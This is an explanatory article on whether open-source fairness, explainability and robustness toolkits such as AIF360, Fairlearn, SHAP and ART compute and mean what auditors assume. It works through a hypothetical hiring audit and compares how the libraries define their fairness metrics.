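# The Validity of Open-Source Fairness, Explainability and Robustness Toolkits Used in AI Assurance

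## What the toolkits do and what it means for one to be valid

Organisations that build or buy AI systems often have to show that a system treats groups fairly, that its decisions can be explained, and that small changes to its input do not greatly change its output. Much of the evidence comes from toolkits, which are open-source libraries that measure or change the fairness, explainability or robustness of an AI system. An auditor loads a model and some data, calls a function, and gets a number or a chart. This result goes into a report to support an assurance claim, which is a statement about the system, backed by evidence, that others will rely on.

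Some official testing schemes include these libraries. Two Singaporean agencies launched a testing framework and toolkit called AI Verify in May 2022, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The legal blog Data Protection Report lists AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and SHAP among its components. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, said the principles covered by the first version were chosen partly because open-source tools or established methods were available. What the libraries could measure therefore influenced what companies tested. This makes it important that the libraries compute what their documentation describes, and that the results mean what auditors take them to mean.

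### The main libraries

Three widely used fairness libraries date from 2018. AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) came from IBM Research. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a first release with over 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing bias. Fairlearn began at Microsoft in May 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021 (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, *Fairlearn*, 2023). Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, also appeared in May 2018. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) presents it as an audit tool for policymakers as well as data scientists, with a web application for people who do not program.

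The explanation methods LIME and SHAP both came out of research at the University of Washington, and each has a library of the same name. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. Captum is a Facebook AI library for models written in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. The paper *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes the library as a collection of many explanation methods under one interface.

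Attack libraries try to make a model fail. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Google Brain and elsewhere wrote CleverHans, described in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016). Researchers at the University of Tübingen built Foolbox, described in *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), to improve on CleverHans by supporting more frameworks and more definitions of failure. IBM Research released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), and moved it to the Linux Foundation in July 2020.

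### One audit, from data to report

The audit below is invented, but companies do run similar ones. X0PA, a recruitment software firm, uses a gradient boosting model (many small decision trees whose outputs add up) to predict which candidates its clients will shortlist. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring*, X0PA spent about two weeks learning AI Verify's inputs and outputs, and still uses the toolkit, especially for fairness checks.

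Suppose an auditor receives a model of that kind and the records of 200 past applicants. Each record holds the applicant's features (years of experience, a skills test score and so on), sex, the recruiters' verdict on whether the person was qualified, and the model's prediction ("shortlist" or "reject").

The fairness library comes first. The auditor names a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race by which a fairness test groups people. Fairlearn's main tool, MetricFrame, takes three columns of data (true outcomes, predictions and protected attributes) and returns whatever metric the auditor chose, separately for each group. Underneath, the work is counting:

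| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted (true positives) | 24 | 40 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives) | 16 | 10 |
| Unqualified but shortlisted (false positives) | 6 | 10 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives) | 54 | 40 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive prediction. Here the model shortlisted 30 of 100 women (30%) and 50 of 100 men (50%). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the model predicts positive. The model shortlisted 24 of the 40 qualified women (60%) and 40 of the 50 qualified men (80%). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the model predicts positive. The model shortlisted 6 of the 60 unqualified women (10%) and 10 of the 50 unqualified men (20%).

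Equalized odds requires TPR and FPR to each be the same in every group. In this model, TPR differs between groups by 20 points and FPR by 10 points. Aequitas reports ratios to a reference group. With men as the reference, the ratio of selection rates is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, well below the range of 0.8 to 1.25 that Saleiro and colleagues derive from the "80% rule", a common threshold for disparity. Libraries differ in how they reduce such gaps to one figure.

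Next the auditor wants to know what drives the scores. An explanation library returns attributions, each a number for how much one input feature contributed to one prediction. SHAP's attributions are based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. Suppose a model uses two features, experience and a test result. Its average score is 0.30, and one applicant scores 0.80. Her expected score is 0.40 if only her experience is known and 0.50 if only her test result is known. If experience is added first, it contributes 0.10 and the test result then contributes 0.40. In the other order, the test result contributes 0.20 and experience 0.30. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.20 for experience and 0.30 for the test result, which add up to the difference between her score and the average.

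LIME computes its attributions differently. It makes altered copies of the applicant's record, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model near that one case. The output is a short list of features with weights, which can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues had a classifier that distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. They also warn that an explanation faithful to the model around one case may not describe the model as a whole. Captum would be relevant if the company had used a neural network instead of trees.

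Our auditor runs the attack library last. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it, and the perturbation budget is the largest alteration an attack may make, measured by a stated distance. The auditor sets the budget so that no feature may move by more than 2% of its range, then runs one of the attacks in ART, which supports gradient-boosted trees. Before the attack, the model classifies 158 of the 200 applicants (79%) correctly. The attack finds alterations that make the model misclassify 48 of those 158. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly after an attack within the budget, which here is 110 of 200, or 55%.

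This step suits a hiring audit less well than the other two. It relies on small changes to the input leaving the right answer unchanged, which is true of a few pixels in a picture of a cat but may not be true of an applicant's test score. AI Verify's robustness test uses a method called the boundary attack, which adds enough noise to an input to cause a mistake and then reduces the noise as far as it can while still causing the mistake. The AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* notes that the method was made for images and that results on tabular data "may warrant caution".

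A person or a program then writes the report. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), a dummy document about a credit-risk model, shows how such a report can present the results. Its SHAP chart ranks eight features by the average size of their contribution, with gender fourth and race fifth. The text beside the chart advises the company on which features to share with stakeholders but does not comment on the model's use of race and gender. On the robustness page, accuracy falls from 50% to 26%, which the text calls a "24.08% drop". The drop is 24 percentage points, or about half of the model's correct answers. The page also omits the perturbation budget, which readers need because almost any model will fail if the noise is large enough. Rauber and colleagues ask people who report Foolbox results to state the library version, the inputs, the attacks, any changed settings,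 the criterion for failure and the distance measure. The sample page does not give enough information for a reader to repeat the test.

### Four levels of validity

A result like "TPR gap: 20 points" can go wrong at any of four levels between the code and the conclusion, and fixing a problem at one level does not fix problems at the others.

Code correctness means that the program computes the formula given in its documentation. A library would be incorrect if its manual defined FPR as above but its code divided false positives by all applicants instead of by the unqualified ones. For the hiring data, it would return 6% for women and 10% for men, a gap of 4 points when the true gap is 10.

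Definition fit means that the documented formula measures the concept it is named after. Social scientists call much the same thing construct validity, and Weerts and colleagues cover it in Fairlearn's user guide. For example, a library that passes on code correctness might offer a "fairness gap", documented as the difference in accuracy between groups. In our table the model is right about 78 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men, so the library correctly returns 2 points. But "fairness gap" is the wrong name for that number, because the model rejects 40% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men.

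The sample report has a milder version of the same problem. Its overview describes fairness as the system making the same decision "even if an attribute is changed", but the technical test compares error rates between two genders. A model that never receives gender as an input automatically meets the first standard but can still fail the second, because other inputs may correlate with gender.

Estimate reliability means that the result would stay much the same with another sample, seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) or reasonable setting. Even when a library computes the TPR gap correctly and that gap is the right measure, the estimate can be unreliable. If the data include only five qualified applicants over sixty, changing one decision moves that group's TPR by 20 points. Results from explanation libraries can also vary with the settings a user chooses. Kokhlikyan and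 colleagues point out that several of Captum's methods depend on a baseline, a value that represents the absence of a feature, which the user has to choose with care. For images, common choices are black, white and an average of the two.

Claim support means that the result justifies the statement based on it. Suppose the sample is now huge, the TPR and FPR gaps both stay close to zero month after month, and the company announces that its hiring process does not discriminate. The result doesn't justify that statement, because "qualified" in the data meant that recruiters had judged the person qualified. If the recruiters underrated women, the small gaps show only that the model matched their judgments about equally well for men and women. The test also covered only sex and stopped at the shortlist, before any interview. The company could safely have made the narrower claim that the model's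 error rates, measured against recruiters' judgments, were about equal for men and women.

The people who write the fairness libraries mostly accept this last limit. Bellamy and colleagues concede that their metrics do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations, and Weerts and colleagues hold that nobody can guarantee that a system is fair. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues note in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) that IBM confines AIF360 to allocation or risk assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes. That scope includes hiring but excludes much else that people do with AI.

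### Why a wrong number can go unnoticed

The faulty FPR function above returns 6% and 10% instead of crashing, so nothing prompts anyone to fix it. Both values are believable, and an auditor who has never seen this model before has no reason to expect the correct values of 10% and 20%. The auditor lacks a test oracle, an independent way of knowing the right answer for a test case, and would have little need for the tool if that answer were already available.

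Fairness rates are easy to check, since anyone can recount a small table by hand. Attributions are harder to check. Exact Shapley values need the model's expected output for every subset of features, and twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP usually approximates or uses the structure of a particular kind of model. The attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average score, and checking this sum catches some errors but misses others. If the code had swapped the two values in the earlier example, giving experience 0.30 and the test result 0.20, the total would still be 0.50, but the applicant would receive a false account of her score.

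Faults in the tool are most troublesome in robustness tests, because they tend to make the model look better. Papernot and colleagues note that high accuracy under attack may indicate either a robust model or a weak implementation of the attack. For example, if a bug made the hiring audit's attack take steps that were too short, the attack might fool the model on 20 applicants instead of 48, and measured robust accuracy would be 69% instead of 55%.

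Papernot and colleagues also argue that researchers who use CleverHans can be assured that high accuracy corresponds to a robust model. That seems too strong, because a shared implementation makes two results comparable, but the attack it implements can still be weak. Rauber and colleagues are more careful. They consider it nearly impossible in practice to find the smallest successful perturbation, so every attack is a heuristic that may fail and lead its user to overestimate the model's robustness. They recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found. This reduces the error but doesn't show how much remains.

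The maintainers know that their own code can change results. Bellamy and colleagues mention that building AIF360's public web demonstration, which runs the real library, helped them debug a few items in the code. The CleverHans team raises the major version number whenever a bug fix changes a benchmark result, and states in the release notes whether the change invalidates older results. If an audit report omits the version number, readers cannot tell whether such a correction affects its findings.

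## How far the toolkits have been tested, maintained and repaired

An auditor who cannot check a library's numbers relies on others to have tested the code and to keep repairing it. Several recent surveys examined how often this happens, mostly for fairness libraries, using documentation, code histories and user reports. None of them recalculated a library's results.

### What passed for validation

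Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI and found documented validation for only 82 (36.3%). The paper gives the number without validation as 151, which cannot be right because the two groups would then total 233. Its percentage for that group, 63.7%, corresponds to 144 tools.

Kuehnert and colleagues passed a tool if its own documentation mentioned a hypothetical case study, an experiment, a test of the code, a pilot or some real use. They wanted to know whether tools are usable and effective, so they accepted even an invented example of how to apply a tool. Of these kinds of evidence, only a test of the code bears directly on whether the code is correct. Their 226 tools also include checklists and documentation templates, which have no code to test.

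The paper's examples of validated tools include AIF360 and Aequitas, but an auditor can learn very little from this about whether AIF360 divides false positives by the right total. The review excluded single explanation methods, so its count doesn't cover LIME or SHAP. Outsiders may also have tested a tool after its release, so a missing validation doesn't prove neglect. But Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that organisations rarely look for such evidence when the tool's documentation doesn't mention it.

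AIF360's front page on GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, has a badge for continuous integration, which means that automated checks run whenever someone changes the code. How much these checks help depends on what they compare the output with. A test that only checks whether the code still returns last year's answer can pass even if that answer was wrong.

### Who uses the libraries

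Heavy use could make up for some of the missing tests, because users find faults that developers missed. According to Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, a page on a site that tracks open-source packages, people and automated systems downloaded AIF360 about 21,600 times a month in 2025. However, the public code that calls these libraries is mostly research and coursework.

For *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched GitHub in March 2025 for code that imports one of seven fairness libraries. They found 1,096 repositories (project folders that store code and its history) and sorted them by hand. About a quarter reproduced experiments from research papers, and almost a quarter held teaching material. Only 31, or 2.8%, applied machine learning to a practical problem. After the researchers removed copies and projects that mentioned a library only in documentation or sample code,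 20 remained.

Even 20 may be too high, because eight of those projects look like university coursework. All eight began between September and November 2024 and were last changed between 9 and 17 December, and two belong to accounts whose names seem to include a course code. Of the 20, the model-serving platform KServe has more than 4,000 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), and none of the others has more than two.

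The 20 projects contained 106 calls to fairness functions, of which 99 measured bias and seven tried to reduce it. The measuring code was typically added early and stayed for years almost unchanged, while the median mitigation routine lasted 140 days. The search missed functions imported under another name, so 106 is a minimum, but the imbalance is still large. Users run the metric code far more than the mitigation code, so faults in mitigation routines are less likely to be found.

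Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, applied looser criteria and covered 13 libraries. They found 204 repositories that actually used at least one of the libraries. Of these, 60 addressed a specific problem, such as credit approval or disease prediction, and the rest were for learning and general exploration. Neither study could see private code, where a company's internal audits would normally be.

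### Upkeep

A library can break when the packages it relies on change, even if its own code stays the same. According to its installation guide, AIF360 needs specific versions of many Python packages, which may conflict with a user's other projects. The guide lists support for Python 3.8 to 3.11, although Python 3.12 came out in October 2023.

*What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examined 61 open-source fairness projects. It classed 32.2% as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived, meaning the owner has made the repository read-only. It also reports that 53% became inactive within their first three years. The paper's totals are inconsistent. It gives 50, 61 and 62 projects in different places, and its percentages fit a total of 59.

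A bigger problem is that the "inactive" labels are a classifier's predictions. Mim and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,003 other repositories, then used it to label the fairness projects based on features such as the number of contributors and the longest gap between commits (saved changes to the code). A small library that does one thing correctly and needs no further work could easily be labelled "inactive".

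Mim and colleagues, whose activity data run to 2024, discuss AIF360 as an active project. In June 2026, the library's Ecosyste.ms page dated the last upload of changes to more than a year earlier, and a count from about mid-2025 found two commits in the preceding year. Both accounts could be right if work on the library slowed sharply after 2024. Some of the page's data were nine months old in June 2026, so they may not reflect a later revival. Fairlearn looks healthier in the figures to 2024, which show a steady flow of proposed changes each year.

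Smaller tools fare worse. In *From Literature to Practice*, Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues (2024) tried to run 41 fairness-testing tools from the research literature, allowing two hours for each, and got five running. Four of the five had received no updates since the studies that introduced them. The fifth was scikit-fairness. Das and colleagues note that its repository gives Fairlearn as its new name, so the one maintained tool may well have been Fairlearn.

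AIF360 was among the 41 but did not make the five. Yet LTDD, one of the five, needs AIF360 to run, so Nguyen and colleagues evidently could install AIF360. Their test fairly measures how quickly a newcomer can get started from the instructions, but an auditor with a week to spare would get further.

### Faults in AIF360's data loaders and mitigation routines

Each project on GitHub has a public issue list, where users report faults, ask questions and request features. AIF360's issue list from 9 May 2024 contains several reports about the parts of the library that supply example data and reduce bias.

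The first concerns the Adult dataset, the field's standard example, a set of US census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In November 2022 a user opened issue 421, titled "Broken load_preproc_data_adult" after the function that loads a prepared version of the data. The maintainers marked it as a good first issue for newcomers, which suggests that they expected an easy repair. The issue was still open 17 months later. The function also matters to people who use AIF360's demonstration notebook for Learning Fair Representations (LFR), a mitigation method, because the notebook imports it.

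LFR is also the subject of issue 440. The method replaces each person's record with a blend of a few typical records, called prototypes, and chooses them so as to keep a weighted sum of three errors small. With the defaults in AIF360's documentation, that sum is

0.01 × reconstruction error + 1 × prediction error + 50 × unfairness between groups.

The first term in LFR's objective keeps the new records close to the old ones, the second keeps them useful for prediction, and the third makes the groups look alike. In January 2023 a user reported that LFR always returned a dataset with a single class when given data with more than two. This issue was also still open in May 2024.

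The documentation specifies data with two classes, so the user had gone outside the method's stated scope, but the routine returned a result anyway. If the hiring company sorted applicants into "reject", "reserve" and "shortlist", and LFR returned a dataset in which everyone was a "reject", the selection rate would be 0% for both women and men. An auditor who looked only at the gap between the two rates would record a complete success. Checking that the output still contains every class takes one line of code, and it would be wise with two classes as well, because the default weights heavily favour fairness over prediction.

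These faults may have been repaired even though their issues are still open, since developers sometimes fix a problem and forget to close the report. But the repository had only two commits in the year to about mid-2025, which left little room for repairs. Other reports in the same list were also unresolved, including one from June 2023 that the mitigation method MetaFairClassifier failed with certain data loaders.

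A later report is harder to judge. JorritMontijn (2025), in *disparate impact remover has no effect on disparate impact metric*, describes running a routine that is supposed to adjust people's feature values until the groups' distributions match. Full repair gave exactly the same data as no repair. The user, who was working through the library's R interface, couldn't tell whether the function was broken or the documentation unclear. The unchanged metric may be expected, since the method edits features but not outcomes, and a metric calculated from the recorded outcomes should stay the same. But the features should have changed, so identical features point to a fault or a mistake in the call. Nobody had replied when the page was saved the following month.

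### Why published comparisons of mitigation methods disagree

Even when a loader works, its defaults affect what data the user gets. The full Adult dataset has 48,842 records, according to the *load_data* documentation for Deepchecks, another testing library. Many researchers use only the 45,222 records with no missing values. AIF360's newer loader drops incomplete records by default and lists no columns to remove, while its older one removes a column of census weights, which indicate how many people each record represents. Both reduce race to "White" and "Non-white".

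Such choices can change a fairness result before any mitigation. In the hiring audit, the model shortlisted 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a gap of 20 percentage points. Suppose 20 of the women and 10 of the men have no skills test score, and the model shortlisted two of those women and five of those men. Dropping the incomplete records leaves 28 of 80 women (35%) and 45 of 90 men (50%), so the gap is 15 points. If one team keeps all the records and reduces the gap from 20 points to 16, its method will look worse than the untreated model of a team that dropped the incomplete records.

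Han, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *FFB*, compared the accuracy that five papers on fairness methods had reported for the Adult dataset and found figures from about 0.68 to 0.85. For a German credit dataset, the figures from three of the papers ranged from about 0.69 to 0.78. Han and colleagues attribute these inconsistencies to differences in how researchers prepared the data and split it into training and test sets.

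Data preparation can't fully explain the differences in accuracy, because the five papers tested different methods and some methods reduce accuracy to increase fairness. But two of the five papers report accuracy of 70% or below on the Adult data. Roughly three quarters of the people in that data earn $50,000 or less, so a program that gave this answer for everybody would be right about 75% of the time. Readers can't tell from the published numbers alone how much accuracy was lost to the fairness method and how much to the data preparation.

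Han and colleagues therefore ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, preparing the data the same way throughout. The best balance of accuracy and fairness came from HSIC, a method that penalises statistical dependence between the predictions and the protected attribute, and which earlier papers had seldom used for comparison. They also showed that some datasets are poorly suited to testing mitigation methods. Over ten runs on the Adult data, an ordinary model's gap in selection rates between men and women averaged 16.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.7. On the German data, which has only 1,000 records, the gap averaged 7.4 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, so an apparent four-point reduction from a mitigation method could be due to chance.

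These experiments make the methods comparable, but Han and colleagues wrote their own implementations. A good result for a method in their benchmark doesn't carry over to the AIF360 or Fairlearn version, which could have its own faults.

### What an issue count can show

A library may have few reported issues because few people use it. Das and colleagues collected 989 issues and 3,223 comments from 11 of the 13 libraries they studied. The other two, GerryFair and Black Box Auditing, had no reported issues, most likely because few people were using the code. They had 28 and 121 stars, compared with 1,679 for AIF360 and 1,230 for Fairlearn.

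Das and colleagues sorted the 4,212 texts into ten topics using topic modelling, in which an algorithm groups texts by the words that tend to occur together and people then name the groups. Questions about datasets made up 33% of the discussions, requests for opinions 20% and ways of preparing features 12%. Other topics included installation, requests for new functions, and which metric to use. Troubleshooting, which covered reporting and fixing bugs, made up 1%.

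This 1% is not the share of bugs, since the paper's example of a dataset question is about a dataset that throws an error, which many people would call a bug. The paper's summary also lists troubleshooting among the frequent difficulties, which is hard to reconcile with such a small topic. The study is a good guide to what people discuss, which is often how to use the libraries properly, but it doesn't measure how many faults the libraries contain.

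Issue labels don't help much. Mim and colleagues found that only 19 of the projects they studied labelled issues by type, and only three labelled all of them. In the Ecosyste.ms tally of 121 AIF360 issues, 55 are labelled "good first issue" and two are labelled "bug". The same page reports 210 open issues, more than the tally's total of open and closed issues, so the two figures clearly don't cover the same set.

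Issue counts also depend on who does the reporting. One user wrote seven of 14 entries opened in AIF360's issue list between November 2022 and April 2024, all within two weeks in January 2023 and mostly about data with more than two classes. Samuel Hoffman, who made more commits to the library than anyone else, opened ten of the 121 issues in the Ecosyste.ms tally. A developer who records planned work as issues will make a project look worse by this measure.

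The faults that matter most to an auditor are the least likely to be reported, because users have to encounter and notice a fault before they can report it. Suppose a library has 10,000 users, and one in 50 of those who notice a fault reports it. An installation error that stops 1,000 people will produce about 20 reports, because everyone it affects notices. A wrong denominator in a popular metric might affect 5,000 people. If one in 1,000 of them recalculates the figure by hand, five will notice, and the expected number of reports is 0.1. These figures are invented, but the real numbers of reports probably differ in the same direction. Among the 14 AIF360 entries, only number 528, about the average odds metric, is a dispute over what a fairness metric measures.

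A project that Das and colleagues use as an example shows how easily working code can produce such a number. Its developer used AIF360 to look for ethnic bias in the London Metropolitan Police's use of force. The code takes the library's disparate impact figure, which is the ratio of one group's selection rate to the other's, subtracts 0.5 and drops any minus sign. It should subtract 1, because equal treatment gives a ratio of 1. As written, the code returns 0.5 for two groups with identical rates and 0.1 for the hiring model, whose ratio was 0.6, so the less fair model gets the better (lower) score. The library calculates the ratio correctly, and the program runs without an error.

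## How fairness metrics are coded, and where libraries define them differently

AIF360 and Fairlearn can return different numbers for the same predictions even when both compute correctly, because they define several metrics differently. Often the numbers differ only in sign. In one case, however, AIF360 returns 0, which its documentation describes as equality, for a model that Fairlearn scores at 0.20.

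### The formulas and their defaults

Statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups' selection rates. To calculate it, AIF360 needs to know which group is "privileged", meaning the group the auditor thinks the model may favour. Everyone else counts as unprivileged. AIF360 then computes

selection rate of the unprivileged group − selection rate of the privileged group.

The hiring model in the earlier example shortlisted 30% of women and 50% of men. With men as the privileged group, subtracting their rate from the women's gives −0.20, and the minus sign shows that women were shortlisted less often. In Fairlearn, the metric is named demographic parity difference and has no privileged group. It is the highest selection rate minus the lowest, which gives 0.20 here and is never negative.

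The disparate impact ratio uses the same two selection rates. AIF360 divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, and Fairlearn divides the lowest rate by the highest. Both calculations give 0.60 for the hiring model.

Equalized odds involves a gap in TPR and a gap in FPR, so a single score has to combine them. Fairlearn's equalized odds difference finds the largest TPR gap and the largest FPR gap between any two groups, and by default returns the larger of the two. This setting has the name "worst_case", and the alternative, "mean", returns their average. AIF360's average odds difference keeps the signs:

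½ × [(FPR unprivileged − FPR privileged) + (TPR unprivileged − TPR privileged)].

AIF360 also offers an average odds error, which drops any minus sign from each gap before averaging. For the hiring model the results are:

| | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| TPR and FPR gaps combined | −0.15 (signed mean) or 0.15 (absolute mean) | 0.20 (worst case) or 0.15 (mean) |

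Some of AIF360's defaults can change these results without raising an error. By default, the functions treat the group labelled 1 as privileged. If the company's data used 1 for women and 0 for men, and the auditor kept the default, the difference would change from −0.20 to +0.20 and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.67.

The functions for selection rates also accept data without predictions and then compare the true outcomes, which is useful for examining a dataset before training. But if our auditor forgot to pass in the predictions, AIF360 would compare the 40% of women and 50% of men whom recruiters judged qualified. It would return a difference of −0.10 and a ratio of 0.80, which look much better than the model's real results.

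A third default concerns division by zero. If the model selects 10% of the unprivileged group and nobody from the privileged group, the ratio is undefined. AIF360 issues a warning and returns 0. A ratio of 0 normally means that the model selected nobody from the unprivileged group, which is the opposite of what happened.

Fairlearn has fewer such pitfalls, but the gap it reports depends on its "method" setting. The default compares groups with each other, while "to_overall" compares each group with the whole sample. The hiring model shortlisted 40% of all applicants, so "to_overall" halves the gap from 0.20 to 0.10.

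### Fixed groups and largest gaps

With more than two groups, the libraries can compute gaps that differ in size as well as sign. The *Common fairness metrics* chapter of Fairlearn's user guide uses 18 made-up records in three groups. The selection rates are 75% in group a, 50% in group b and 50% in group c, so Fairlearn's difference is 0.25.

AIF360's result depends on which group the user sets as privileged, because it pools the other two. Its formula gives −0.25 if group a is privileged, about +0.08 if group b is, and +0.10 if group c is. Pooling can hide a gap completely. Suppose the privileged group has a selection rate of 50%, and two other groups of equal size have rates of 70% and 30%. The pooled rate is 50%, so AIF360 returns 0, while Fairlearn returns 0.40.

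An auditor can avoid the problem in AIF360 by comparing the groups one pair at a time. AIF360's fixed direction also shows when a gap reverses over time. If women's selection rate moved from 10 percentage points below men's to 10 points above, AIF360's figure would go from −0.10 to +0.10, but Fairlearn's would stay at 0.10. Fairlearn's approach suits an auditor who has many groups and no prior view about which one the model favours, although the largest of many gaps is more likely to be due to chance.

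Other libraries follow one approach or the other. The help page *Equalized odds* for the R package yardstick describes a default that returns the largest gap between any two groups, as Fairlearn does. The TorchMetrics functions documented in Lightning AI's *Group Fairness* likewise compare the lowest and highest rates. AWS's *Disparate Impact (DI)* defines the metric as a ratio with a fixed direction, as AIF360 does.

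### Ratios above 1 and signs that point the wrong way

In the hiring example, both libraries returned a ratio of 0.60 because the unprivileged group had the lower selection rate. Suppose instead that the model selects 50% of the unprivileged group and 40% of the privileged group. AIF360 computes 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25, and Fairlearn computes 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Both results follow from the libraries' current documentation.

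These two numbers carry nearly the same information, since 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. AIF360's guidance for ranking models by a ratio is to take the smaller of the ratio and its inverse, which gives Fairlearn's figure whenever there are two groups. Fairlearn's figure doesn't show which group did better.

A threshold designed for one version can give the wrong result when applied to the other. If the unprivileged group's rate rose to 60%, AIF360's ratio would be 1.5 and Fairlearn's would be about 0.67. A script that accepts any ratio of at least 0.8, a cut-off borrowed from US employment law, would pass the model with AIF360 and fail it with Fairlearn. The range of 0.8 to 1.25 that Saleiro and colleagues use in Aequitas would give the same result with either library, because 1.25 is the inverse of 0.8.

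The key to a signed difference, which explains what positive and negative values mean, has to match the order of subtraction. IBM's *Statistical parity difference evaluation metric*, a help page for the company's commercial software, explains a value under 0 as "Higher benefits for the monitored group". The monitored group is the one the user wants to check, such as women in the hiring example. IBM's *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics*, for an earlier product, gives the same key.

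The key is correct if the software subtracts the monitored group's rate from the reference group's. AIF360 subtracts in the opposite order, so the key is backwards for its results, and anyone who used it to interpret AIF360's −0.20 would wrongly conclude that the hiring model favoured women. The newer page also gives the metric's range as 0.0 to 1.0, which excludes the negative values that the key explains.

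### When an average odds difference of zero hides a gap

In AIF360's average odds difference, a gap in TPR can cancel a gap in FPR. Take a model with these rates:

| | Unprivileged group | Privileged group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| TPR | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

AIF360's average odds difference is ½ × (0.20 − 0.20) = 0. The absolute version is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20, and Fairlearn's worst case is also 0.20. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same in both groups, and here each differs by 0.20. The average odds difference is still 0, which, according to AIF360's documentation, "indicates equality of odds".

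The difference matters to the people concerned. Suppose each group contains 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants. The model shortlists 60 qualified and 30 unqualified applicants from the unprivileged group, and 80 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants from the privileged group. It shortlists 90 people from each group, but correctly classifies 65% of the unprivileged group and 85% of the privileged group.

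The equal number of selections explains what the metric really measures. As *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) sets out, a group's selection rate is a weighted mix of its two rates:

selection rate = (share qualified × TPR) + (share unqualified × FPR).

If half of each group is qualified, each group's selection rate is the average of its TPR and FPR, so the gap in selection rates equals AIF360's average odds difference. The metric is therefore the statistical parity difference the model would have if half of each group were qualified and its TPRs and FPRs stayed the same. It measures which group gets more positive predictions, after adjusting for how many people in each group are qualified. It doesn't measure whether the model makes each kind of error equally often in both groups.

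For example, if a model gets every decision right for the privileged group and every decision wrong for the unprivileged group, the FPR gap is +1 and the TPR gap is −1. The average odds difference is then 0, while Fairlearn's worst-case value is 1.0, the maximum.

A company could also reach 0 without shortlisting any additional qualified applicants. The original hiring model has an average odds difference of −0.15 because it shortlists a smaller share of women than men among both the qualified and the unqualified. Suppose the company changes it to shortlist 24 of the 60 unqualified women instead of six, and changes no other decision. Women's FPR rises from 10% to 40%, which is 20 points above men's, while their TPR remains 20 points below. AIF360's score improves from −0.15 to 0 and Fairlearn's stays at 0.20, although the model still rejects 16 of the 40 qualified women.

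The metric does have uses. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, describe it as a measure of whether a model favours one group over the other. They correctly state that a value of 0 means only that the sum of TPR and FPR is the same in both groups, which they call a partial condition for equalized odds. They pair the metric with the equal opportunity difference, which is the TPR gap alone. If both are 0, the FPR gap must also be 0, and the model satisfies equalized odds. In the example above, the equal opportunity difference is −0.20, so an auditor who reported both numbers would see the problem.

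### How Fairlearn's developers noticed

The cancellation came up when Ian Eisenberg tried to add the metric to Fairlearn, in the discussion of pull request 960, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*. A pull request is a proposed code change that other developers review before accepting. Eisenberg had written a function named average_odds_difference, and a reviewer asked what it would be useful for.

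The reply was that the metric did not seem more revealing than equalized odds, but that people discussed it, possibly because AIF360 included it. It would suit users who cared about both rates equally and wanted a certain level of performance across the two. One maintainer would accept the function but disliked that a very low false positive rate could make up for a very high false negative rate (the share of actual positives that the model rejects), and generally advises people to compute the two rates separately.

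Miro Dudík, who co-wrote the Fairlearn paper, then compared the proposal with AIF360 and found that they calculated different things. Eisenberg's function took absolute values before averaging, whereas AIF360 allows the two gaps to "cancel out" when their signs differ. Another reviewer was "very surprised" by this and asked whether avoiding such cancellation was the whole point of looking at FPR and TPR separately.

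The maintainers' qualified support was therefore for a function in which differences in the two rates couldn't cancel out. The argument for that function, that it shows the level of performance across both rates, doesn't apply to AIF360's version, which gives a perfect score to a model that is always right for one group and always wrong for the other. The name "average odds difference" evidently suggests an average of two absolute differences, since a developer who set out to add the metric known from AIF360 wrote a different one.

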